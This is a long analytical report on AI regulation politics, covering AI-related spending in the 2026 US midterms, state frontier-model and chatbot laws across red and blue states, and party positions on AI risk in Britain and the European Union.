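House Speaker Mike Johnson said in mid-September that he would call members back for a vote "if we had the solution". He warned against rushing into rules that Congress didn't yet understand, and wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the AI companies to meet first. Some House Democrats asked him to delay the coming recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

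Johnson got a meeting on September 29, when the companies signed the White House accord. Afterwards he promised to "keep steady hands at the wheel" but did not commit to a bill. There are good reasons not to write a complicated law in a few weeks, but he did not describe the law he would eventually want, so it was hard to tell whether he wanted more time or opposed a law altogether.

Democrats agreed that the matter was urgent but disagreed about what to do. Sanders and Casar wanted a ban, Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted OpenAI to submit to federal safety reviews, and Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a bipartisan committee with the power to compel testimony. Basu reported that former President Barack Obama was privately urging the party to make AI a top priority.

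In the House, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu led a push for a special AI committee. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was reportedly open to it, but Democrats on the committees that already oversee AI could resist. The committee would let Democrats investigate AI companies together without first deciding whether to ban, license or audit frontier models.

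### Who paid for the AI campaigns

AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections, according to the Transformer tracker count that Gage cited on November 6. Groups that want stronger rules spent $44.4 million, and the tech right spent $27.9 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports a higher total from another tracker, Tech Influence Watch, of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Both counts came before the groups' post-election filings, due on December 3, so the final total may be higher. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that Elon Musk alone gave more than $400 million in the midterms.

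| Group | Main backers | How it treated the parties | Results in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | A separate arm for each party | Its Republicans lost all three competitive races it entered; its wins were mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million to its nonprofit); Dario Amodei and Anthropic researchers | A separate arm for each party | Four Democrats won; one Republican won and four lost |
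| Guardrails Alliance | AI-industry employees; teachers' and professors' unions | Opposed four Republicans and one Democrat | All five lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic Party donors | Opposed six Republicans | All six lost |

Leading the Future and Public First both sought allies in both parties. In Florida's 25th district, the industry's network supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won, while Public First supported his Republican opponent, Scott Singer.

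Their most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated Bores without getting a friendlier nominee.

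Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election. According to press counts, almost half of that went to Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, though the federal filings in Transformer's tracker showed $3.2 million. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", won the election. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

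### Did AI decide any races?

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together had the best record. All ten candidates they targeted lost, or 11 if Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, who was on both lists, is counted twice. Nine of the ten were Republicans, whose party did badly across the country. Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans, by Gage's count, and at least seven Senate seats. One was in Kansas, where no Democrat had won a Senate race since 1932, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026).

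Campaign groups also tend to choose opponents they think they can beat. If each of the ten had a 90% chance of losing without any ads about AI, and the races were independent, all ten would lose about 35% of the time (0.9^10). A wave moves many races in the same direction, so it would make ten losses more likely. The wave can't explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, the one Democrat on the lists, but one race is too few to show that the ads worked.

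Public First's record also suggests that party mattered more than AI money. The Democrats it backed won and most of the Republicans it backed lost, though the same network supported both. Curi adds that ads from Public First and Leading the Future largely avoided AI, so many voters who saw them would not have known that AI policy was the reason the ads were running.

Michigan's Senate race gave voters little choice between slowing AI development and speeding it up. The Republican, Mike Rogers, had said after Amodei's essay that "we must slow down development". He lost to Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who wanted to ban superintelligence. A group that Gage classifies as pro-AI had spent about $1 million to help Rogers.

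Newsweek reported the day after the election that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost were AI boosters. That figure means little without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters. Mathur counted most Republicans as favorable to AI, so most of those who lost would probably have been favorable even if the issue had no effect on the results. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win. That is plausible in South Carolina, where Andrews made data centers part of her case against Graham. A researcher could test the claim more widely by comparing the swing in districts that saw ads about AI with the swing in similar districts that did not.

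### Data centers and the exit poll

Voters in ten states also decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers and went against the industry in all but one of them, in Harwood, North Dakota. Ballotpedia's November 6 count gives the same result. These votes are better evidence of what people think than the Senate races, because each measure concerned only data centers. They are not a random sample, since such measures tend to reach the ballot where people are already upset. But in a Gallup survey in May, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community.

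Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio, a state that Trump has won three times. Newsweek found that members of Congress were furthest apart by party on data centers, so Republican members may disagree with many of their own voters. Still, people who vote against a data center because of noise or electricity bills are not expressing a view on catastrophic AI risk.

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that only 1% named AI as what drove their vote, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). Both figures could be right, because a voter can call prices, Trump and AI all major factors but name only one as the main reason. Together, they suggest that AI mattered to many voters but was rarely their main reason. Buchanan's respondents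 also put AI companies and data centers among the industries that Democrats should crack down on, alongside health insurers and drug companies.

### What the new Congress can do

Commentators drew different lessons from the results. Hashim, in Transformer, was optimistic about strong AI legislation, but Londoño, at the Cato Institute, thought Trump's veto could push members who wanted heavy regulation toward a lighter law. In Cato's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, Gardner and Jennifer Huddleston (2026) treated AI's role in the campaign separately from the election's effect on policy. This separation makes sense because the Democratic victory changes what Congress can do even if AI played no part in it.

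Sean Spicer, Trump's first press secretary, was more worried about his party. In *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, Spicer (2026) urged Republicans to write Trump's accord with the AI companies into law so they could win the issue by 2028. All three sources may have drawn the conclusions they wanted. Transformer's main donor funds AI safety work, Cato favors light regulation, and Spicer wants Republicans to win.

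The parties could still negotiate over Spicer's idea. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and its outside audits resemble those in the draft that Obernolte and Trahan wrote in June. But Trump has praised the companies for policing themselves, and a law would presumably add penalties. Before the election, Basu thought that agreement on federal AI regulation was almost unimaginable, probably until early 2029, no matter who won Congress.

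The new House will include two Democrats who wrote state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. They are unlikely to give up state powers without substantial concessions in return. Cruz will lose the Commerce Committee chairmanship in January, but like any senator he can still object to unanimous consent. With 54 seats, Senate Democrats would need six Republicans to end a filibuster against a bill like Warner's and 13 to override a veto.

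## Do red and blue states regulate AI differently?

States passed well over 100 AI laws a year while Congress argued. Republican-led (red) and Democratic-led (blue) states now have similar rules on sexual deepfakes and chatbots for children. They differ most on discrimination and frontier models. Only blue states have full laws on catastrophic AI risk, although most Republican legislators in Illinois voted for that state's law.

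### What the states have passed

Brennen (2026), director of New York University's Center on Technology Policy, reports in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* that states enacted 159 AI laws in 2025 and 109 in 2026 by July 1, slightly fewer than the 121 enacted by the same point in 2025. These figures exclude data center laws, which the center counts separately. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* counts 1,200 AI bills introduced in 2025, so roughly one in eight became law.

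Brennen sorts the laws by subject, by their sponsors' parties, and by whether one party holds a trifecta, meaning the governorship and both chambers of the legislature. By July 2026, 11 of the 16 states with a Democratic trifecta (69%) and 14 of the 23 with a Republican one (61%) had passed an AI law that year. The gap would have closed if two more states with Republican trifectas had passed one.

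| Subject | Blue states | Red states |
|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots | 2 states passed laws in 2025, 6 in 2026 | None in 2025, 8 in 2026 |
| Sexual deepfakes | Laws in many states | Laws in many states |
| Government use | Colorado restricted facial recognition by police and schools | Idaho opened bail software to public inspection; Texas banned social scoring |
| Discrimination | Colorado cut back its law; Illinois covers hiring | Texas bans only intentional discrimination |
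| Frontier models | Full laws in California, New York and Illinois; whistleblower protection in Connecticut | None; Utah's bill stalled |

Most of the new laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, require a warning that the chatbot isn't human and safeguards against self-harm and against sexual content involving minors. Republican-backed bills are more likely to require age checks and parental supervision. The parties still tend to write their own bills. Only 31% of the AI laws passed in the first half of 2026 had sponsors from both parties, about the same as in 2025.

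States often start regulating AI by setting rules for their own use of it, since a legislature can direct its own agencies without confronting an industry. AEI's *More Than 1000 AI Bills Later* describes how University of Florida students analyzed 2025 legislation and found this strategy across the states.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. The developer would also have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent disasters such as a mass-casualty weapon, and to hire an outside auditor every year. Scott Wiener wrote the bill, and a Democratic legislature passed it by 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate.

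Other Democrats helped defeat the bill. Nancy Pelosi and eight other California Democrats in Congress opposed it, while the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models based on their size, regardless of whether they were used for risky purposes, which could give the public a false sense of security about smaller models.

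Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, exactly a year later. It requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. It dropped the earlier bill's general duty of reasonable care, so a company can comply with a weak plan, though outsiders can read the plan and criticize it.

New York weakened its RAISE Act in a similar way. In June 2025 the legislature voted 119 to 22 in the Assembly and 58 to 1 in the Senate for a version that would have barred the release of models posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, got legislators to drop that ban and cut the maximum fine for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million. The final version is close to California's law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and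 creates a state office to supervise them. Hochul signed it eight days after Trump's executive order against state AI laws.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditors will check whether companies follow their own safety plans. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, as Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2026) reported. At least 32 of the 40 House Republicans and 12 of the 19 Senate Republicans must have voted for it, even if every Democrat did. Sponsors had amended the bill to address concerns from Senate Republicans and Anthropic, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark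 AI accountability bill*.

Some free-market conservatives outside the legislatures also support disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### Colorado and Texas

Colorado's 2024 law required companies to take reasonable care that AI did not discriminate in important decisions such as hiring and lending, and to assess their systems' effects, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). The state's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. They failed to agree on changes in two sessions in 2025 and postponed the law instead.

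Colorado's original AI law never took effect. In May 2026 the legislature replaced it with SB 189, by 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. The new law will require companies to tell people when AI helps make an important decision about them and to give them a chance to appeal. "Everybody lost and everybody won," the main sponsor, Democrat Robert Rodriguez, told KUNC (*Colorado's fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law*, 2026). A coalition of unions and consumer groups called the new law a good first step, but Javier Mabrey, a Democrat who voted for it, said it did "nowhere near enough".

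Texas's law, known as TRAIGA, took effect in January 2026, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2025). Republicans wrote it, and it passed with support from both parties. It bans building or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, encourage suicide or crime, or produce sexual images of children. Unequal results alone are not enough to prove intent. Suppose a hiring program rejects older applicants because of a flaw nobody noticed. Colorado's original law would have required the employer to look for such flaws, but the Texas law would not punish the employer, because nobody meant to discriminate.

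### Utah and Florida

Republicans in Utah tried to regulate frontier models in 2026. Representative Doug Fiefia's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety and child-protection plans and would have protected employees who reported dangers. A House committee approved it unanimously (Mintz, 2026).

On February 12, the White House sent Utah legislators a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), that called the bill "unfixable" and gave no legal argument. The bill's Republican sponsor in the Senate said the White House had raised national-security concerns but did not explain them, according to KUER (2026). Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reported that the House majority leader then set the bill aside and that it never got a final vote. Utah's bills on deepfakes and companion chatbots kept advancing,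 according to Cabrera's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill* (2026).

In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis wanted an AI "Bill of Rights" that would let parents control their children's use of companion chatbots. The Republican Senate passed it, but the Republican House speaker, Daniel Perez, refused to bring it up because he agreed with the White House that Washington should regulate AI, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (Levy, 2026) reports that DeSantis replied that the federal government wasn't regulating it.

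### Four triggers

*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, uses early state AI policy to study what turns a new issue partisan. The researchers emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states completed it. They also studied the debates and votes on AI rules that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed between 2019 and 2022. They identify four triggers of polarization: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy area the issue gets attached to.

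Idaho shows how much the definition matters. In 2019, legislators considered a bill on software that predicts whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Supporters first said the software could be racially biased, and opponents called that problem speculative. The sponsor, a Republican, then argued that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. He dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias but kept a provision for public access to its workings, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. The bail insurance industry, which loses business when courts release people without bail, had helped draft the bill.

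How much the parties agreed in Illinois depended on the policy tool. Both parties voted in 2019 to make employers get applicants' consent before using AI to analyze video interviews. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against requiring some of those employers to report applicants' race. The survey found a similar division, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans choosing formal regulation. Most of the other Republicans preferred looser oversight.

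A 2021 Colorado bill on discrimination by insurers' software set insurance companies against civil-rights and consumer groups, and it passed on party lines. A year later, a Colorado bill restricting facial recognition won some Republican votes. Six academics supported it and only two witnesses opposed it. It covered schools as well as police, so legislators could treat it as more than a fight over crime. Because the bills differed in both witnesses and policy area, comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most. The facial-recognition bill won Republican votes even though it was a strict rule, so strictness does not always unite Republicans against a bill.

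The survey is weak evidence of how much Democratic and Republican legislators agreed. Social and ethical risks were a major concern for 76% of the roughly 43 Democrats who responded and 70% of the roughly 84 Republicans. With samples this small, the real gap could be zero or 20 points. Only about 2% of legislators responded, and they may have cared more about AI than those who didn't.

Colorado's later discrimination law was not part of the study, so it offers a fresh test.

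| Trigger | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | AI discriminates | People don't know when AI is judging them |
| Tool | Duty of care, impact assessments | Notice and appeal |
| Participants | Consumer advocates against business | Business, labor and legal leaders in one working group |
| Policy area | Civil rights | Mostly consumer information |

All four triggers moved in the direction that Jacobson and colleagues associate with agreement, and the replacement for the 2024 law passed almost unanimously. But the triggers are meant to explain fights between parties, and the Democrats who had sponsored and signed the 2024 law were among those who wanted to change it. xAI's lawsuit also gave legislators of both parties a reason to agree.

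The triggers do not explain what happened to HB 286 in Utah. The bill used a mild tool and had a Republican sponsor and united committee support, but it failed after the White House signaled its opposition. During the study period, neither party's national leaders were giving state legislators such clear signals on AI.

### Local officials in 2022 and 2023

The surveys of local officials that found the parties further apart on policy than on AI's effects are from the same early period. They are out of date, but they show how quickly views can change. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* surveyed 524 county, city and township officials in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 504 in 2023, after it. Support for regulating AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, halving the gap from 32 points to 16.

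### Party and its rivals

Party control is a good but incomplete guide to which states have frontier AI laws. No state under full Republican control has one, and only three of the 16 under full Democratic control do.

A rival explanation is the industry's location. Most leading American developers are in California, which gives its politicians a reason to protect the industry's jobs. That may help explain why Newsom insisted on a milder law, but California still acted before any other state, and Illinois, which has none of the leading developers, has the strictest law. The size of a state's market may matter more, because a company can't easily stop selling in California. Yet Texas and Florida both have more people than New York, and neither has a frontier law.

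The effect of governors' ambitions is harder to assess. Newsom and Illinois's JB Pritzker are both potential Democratic candidates for president, but Newsom vetoed a strict bill and Pritzker signed one, so ambition alone doesn't predict what a governor will do. Governors clearly matter, though. Newsom, Hochul and Polis all blocked or weakened rules that legislators of their own party had passed, while DeSantis wanted rules that his party's House speaker blocked.

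One-party control doesn't seem to determine whether a state adopts AI laws, either. Jacobson and colleagues cite early research by Parinandi and others that found unemployment and inflation better explained which states adopted them. Individual legislators' party and ideology played a growing role. Brennen's figures for 2026 also show little difference between Democratic and Republican trifectas in whether they pass any AI laws.

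In Republican states, pressure from Trump may influence AI legislation more than legislators' own views do. Twenty-nine states passed AI laws in the first half of 2026, down from 39 a year earlier. Trump's threat to withhold broadband money is probably not the main reason for the drop. States without a new AI law had more money at stake on average, but Brennen calculates that the pattern would reverse once California passed one.

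Many Republican legislators resent the pressure. Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) reports that more than 50 of them, from 22 states, asked Trump to ease it in March 2026. In November, Florida's new House speaker, the Republican Sam Garrison, urged members to treat the dangers of AI as urgent after two years of deferring to Washington, according to Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan's *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term* (2026). If the Florida House passes the chatbot rules that Perez blocked, that would suggest the state's inaction had depended more on Perez's loyalty to the White House than on Republican opinion.

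## How do parties in Britain and the European Union divide over AI risk?

Party matters less to AI policy in Britain and the European Union than in the United States. British prime ministers from both main parties have warned of catastrophe from AI, but none has passed a law on frontier models. The EU did pass one, with support from both the center-left and the center-right. European politicians have disagreed mostly about police surveillance, burdens on business and the interests of their own countries' companies.

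### Sunak and the Bletchley summit

On October 26, 2023, four days before Biden signed his AI order, Britain's Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He warned that mistakes could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, according to LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023). The following week he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the dangers of frontier AI.

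Sunak also set up the AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests frontier models. He said developers should not be "marking their own homework", as Daily Journal's *UK PM Sunak warns against rush to regulate AI* reported. But he declined to legislate. According to City AM's *Rishi Sunak*, he thought Britain had done well by encouraging innovation, and that it was "hard to regulate something if you don't fully understand it".

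Without a law requiring access, the institute could test only the models that companies agreed to show it. In April 2024 Politico reported that most leading developers had not given it access to their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily let it test new models later that year.

Sunak's policy was less odd for a Conservative than it may look to Americans. He treated catastrophic AI risk as a national security issue, and paying civil servants to test models put no new rules on business. Britain had also recently left the EU, which was finishing a much stricter law, so a light approach showed that Britain could act differently. In American terms, he combined the AI safety movement's fears with the tech right's dislike of regulation.

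### Labour's promise

The Labour Party, then in opposition, wanted to make safety testing compulsory. Its technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, said companies should have to tell the government before training models above a certain level of ability, and test them under independent oversight. He also planned to establish the AI Safety Institute in law, Transformer reported. Labour's June 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" for the "handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to LBC's *Labour commits to introducing AI regulation for tech giants* (2024). The EU's law covers far more, as the law firm Bird & Bird noted in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*.

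Labour won the election that July. In the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, the new government promised rules for the most powerful models but no specific AI bill, according to Computing's *King's Speech promises regulation of 'the most powerful AI technologies'*.

By January 2025 the new prime minister, Keir Starmer, was emphasizing growth. His action plan aimed to build data centers faster and use more AI in public services. In February, days after Vice President JD Vance criticized AI safety rules in Paris, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on crime and national security, not on bias or free speech. The institute kept testing models for dangerous abilities, as its American counterpart did after a similar name change.

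The government repeatedly delayed its promised bill, reportedly because ministers wanted to stay in step with the Trump administration. In June 2025 The Guardian reported that Kyle had put off legislation by at least a year in favor of a broader bill that would also cover copyright. A year later Starmer was still telling a technology conference that Britain was "on the precipice of something truly extraordinary", though he also urged technology companies to do more to keep people safe (Moore, 2026, *Keir Starmer says the UK is “on the precipice of something truly*).

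### Burnham's government

Andy Burnham, who replaced Starmer as Labour leader and prime minister later in 2026, talks much more about loss of control. On November 30 he told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and that humans must always keep control of it. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four safeguards that he wants other countries to accept:

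- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham hopes that the G20, a group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027, will adopt these as a "Manchester Compact". His government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Reaching agreement could take a long time, because the G20 includes the United States, which rejected global governance of AI in February.

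Ministers have given several reasons for not legislating alone. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He claimed that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, partly because its copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. The lawyer John Buyers called this "overstating the position" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). A developer that trains a model on unlicensed work risks a lawsuit from the owners, but no law forbids the training itself. Copyright law also doesn't prevent dangerous models, since a company could pay for all its data and still build a model that can't be controlled.

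On December 7, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, made a better argument, telling the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*). His worry has some basis, since companies have sometimes delayed products in the EU because of its rules. But Illinois, which has less than a fifth of Britain's population and no leading developer, passed the strictest frontier AI law in America. Britain can also lose access without passing any law, as it did in June when American export controls barred foreigners from Anthropic's most capable models.

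The government may also be acquiring some of these powers through a cybersecurity bill. In October it proposed adding a clause that would give officials broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, as Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. If companies would leave Britain over a new AI law, they might also leave over this clause.

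### The other British parties

Britain now has five sizable national parties. The table shows each party's support in YouGov's poll of November 15 and 16, 2026, and what it has proposed.

| Party | Support | Position on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 27% | International agreement before a dedicated AI law |
| Conservatives | 23% | Avoid rules that would keep AI companies away |
| Reform UK (populist right) | 21% | Little policy on frontier models; would repeal the Online Safety Act, an internet law |
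| Liberal Democrats | 11% | One regulatory framework across the economy, with protection for privacy and against bias (2024 manifesto) |
| Greens | 9% | Precautionary rules, coordinated with Europe (2024 manifesto) |

The Conservatives have moved away from Sunak's message. In July their leader, Kemi Badenoch, said of AI, "The cat's out of the bag. We can't control it." She wanted to attract developers with cheaper energy and better capital markets, and warned that companies "won't come here" if Britain overregulates (Koopman 2026, *Kemi Badenoch*). Sunak also opposed early laws, so they differ more in how much they say about the danger than in what they would require of companies.

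Some members of Parliament want far stricter rules than any of the three largest parties. On September 8 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban the development and use of superintelligence. Three days later more than 70 members of the two houses asked Burnham to support it and to seek an international agreement. According to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, they included Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians, and 15 were former ministers. The left-winger John McDonnell and the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith both signed.

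The signatures show that the fear crosses party lines, but they come from only about 5% of Parliament, and ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, published the letter. Signers also risked little, because the government had already rejected the bill and a backbencher's bill rarely becomes law without government support. A recorded vote on the cybersecurity clause would be better evidence of where the parties stand.

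### What British voters think

People on the British left and right differ more about particular uses of AI than about whether it needs laws. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *BSA 42*, ranked respondents by their answers to questions about economic values, then compared the most left-wing third with the most right-wing third, about 1,080 people in each.

| Response | Left | Right | Gap (points) |
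|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI | 76% | 70% | 6 |
| A government regulator's approval would make them more comfortable | 58% | 55% | 3 |
| Police facial recognition could lead to false accusations | 63% | 45% | 18 |
| Robotic care assistants could cost jobs | 62% | 44% | 18 |
| AI decisions on welfare could discriminate | 23% | 8% | 15 |

This is roughly the reverse of the American pattern before September 2026, when the parties differed little in how worried they were but more on policy. The comparison is loose because the British researchers compared ideologies instead of parties and did not ask about catastrophic AI risk. Feeling more comfortable with AI because laws exist is also not quite the same as wanting the government to pass them. Still, the small gap on laws matches Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country study, which included Britain.

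Sippy and colleagues also compared libertarians with authoritarians in their British survey, defining libertarians as people who put personal freedom ahead of social order, whatever their views on markets. Laws would reassure 77% of these libertarians and 67% of authoritarians. Many of the libertarians were probably thinking of the state's own use of AI. On a scale from -3 to +3, where a positive score means that benefits outweigh concerns, libertarians gave police facial recognition 0.7 and authoritarians gave it 1.6.

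A December 2025 survey suggests that a British politician could unite the populist right and the left against AI companies, much as Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders have tried to do in America. *UK Compass*, by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, found that 85% of 2,774 adults wanted stronger laws to make AI safe. Of the messages it tested, only the one about reining in billionaires' power over technology appealed to both Green and Reform voters. Most Reform voters preferred it to a pro-business message, although their party has not campaigned much on the subject.

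The report also found that people abandoning Labour were more worried about AI than those staying. Its conclusion that anxiety about AI is "reshaping the electoral map" goes too far, because people who are pessimistic about the country may both dislike the government and fear AI. Labour also recovered from roughly 19% at the time of the survey to 27% by November 2026, even though Britons were becoming more worried about AI, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. The change of leader probably mattered more.

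Burnham could still gain from keeping Labour's 2024 promise of a law on the most powerful AI models. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, calls such a law "good policy and good politics" and argues that dangers that were hypothetical in 2024 have now arrived. But voters may not reward Burnham much for it, since 80% of respondents in the *UK Compass* survey did not trust the government to control AI.

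### Party groups and the EU's AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The European Parliament and the member governments then have to agree on them. Members of the Parliament sit in groups of like-minded parties from different countries. These are the groups that formed after the June 2024 election, from left to right.

| Group | Who belongs to it | Seats out of 720 |
|---|---|---|
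| The Left | Socialists and communists who distrust big companies and police surveillance | 46 |
| Greens/EFA | Environmentalists and regional parties that also stress privacy | 53 |
| Socialists and Democrats | Center-left parties, many with union ties | 136 |
| Renew Europe | Liberals and centrists, including French president Emmanuel Macron's party | 77 |
| European People's Party (EPP) | Center-right parties that want lighter burdens on business | 188 |
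| European Conservatives and Reformists | National conservatives, including Italian prime minister Giorgia Meloni's party | 78 |
| Patriots for Europe | Nationalists, including Marine Le Pen's party in France | 84 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | Far-right parties, led by Alternative for Germany | 25 |

Another 33 members belonged to no group.

The AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021, bans a few uses of AI and sets strict rules for "high-risk" ones such as hiring, lending and policing. Brando Benifei, a center-left Italian, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led the Parliament's work on it.

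The groups fought hardest over live facial recognition, which lets police scan passing crowds for wanted people. In June 2023 the EPP proposed allowing it in exceptional cases, such as searching for a missing child or preventing a terrorist attack. The Parliament rejected the proposal and voted for a full ban. Most member governments wanted their police to have the technology, and the final law allows it for a short list of serious cases, usually with approval from a judge or independent authority. People on the left thought the exceptions were too broad, while many on the right thought a full ban would put victims at risk.

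The center-right also wanted fewer systems to count as high-risk. Under the final law, a developer can avoid the strict rules by documenting that its system poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights, even if it is used in a listed field. The groups disagreed much less about general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. Members from left to right wanted some rules for them, and the main resistance came from governments.

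The groups' disagreements over details barely affected the final votes on the AI Act. The table also includes two later votes.

| Vote in the European Parliament | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiating position on the AI Act, June 14, 2023 | 499 | 28 | 93 |
| Final AI Act, March 13, 2024 | 523 | 46 | 49 |
| Weaker rules on companies' environmental and human-rights duties, November 13, 2025 | 382 | 249 | 13 |
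| Position on delaying parts of the AI Act, March 26, 2026 | 569 | 45 | 23 |

In March 2024, the EPP, Socialists, Renew and Greens together held about 490 seats, so at least about 30 of the votes for the Act must have come from members further left, further right or outside any group. The 46 members who voted against it were too few to be a majority of the EPP, the Socialists or Renew. In June 2023, the 28 members who voted against could have been a majority only of the Left, the smallest group.

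### France, Germany and Italy

In November 2023, with negotiations on the Act nearly finished, the governments of France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models. They argued that the law should regulate how people use AI and leave the technology itself to codes of conduct. Developers would have had to publish information about their models, but at first they would not have faced penalties for breaking the codes.

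This alliance crossed party lines. Macron is a centrist, the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, was a Social Democrat governing with Greens and liberals, and Meloni leads a party of the populist right. National industry explains the alliance better than party does. France had Mistral, a start-up that hoped to compete with OpenAI and had Macron's former digital minister, Cédric O, as an adviser. Germany had Aleph Alpha, which had just announced about $500 million in funding. Italy had no comparable developer, so its government may have been thinking more of the manufacturers that would use the models.

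The final law was weaker than the Parliament wanted but stricter than the three governments had asked for. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and have a policy for respecting copyright, with some exemptions for open models. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". Its developer must test it for dangers, secure it and report serious incidents. EU regulators can fine developers that break these rules.

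### Delaying the Act

After the 2024 election moved the Parliament to the right, the Commission began to cut back regulation, citing competitiveness. In February 2025, the same week as Vance's speech in Paris, it announced that it would withdraw a proposed AI liability directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. It said it saw no prospect of agreement. Axel Voss, the German EPP member in charge of the proposal in the Parliament, opposed the withdrawal, so even the center-right disagreed about which rules were a burden.

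On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several technology laws. It would delay the AI Act's high-risk rules, due to apply in August 2026, because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. Many businesses had asked for a delay. Civil-rights groups called the package a major rollback of people's digital rights.

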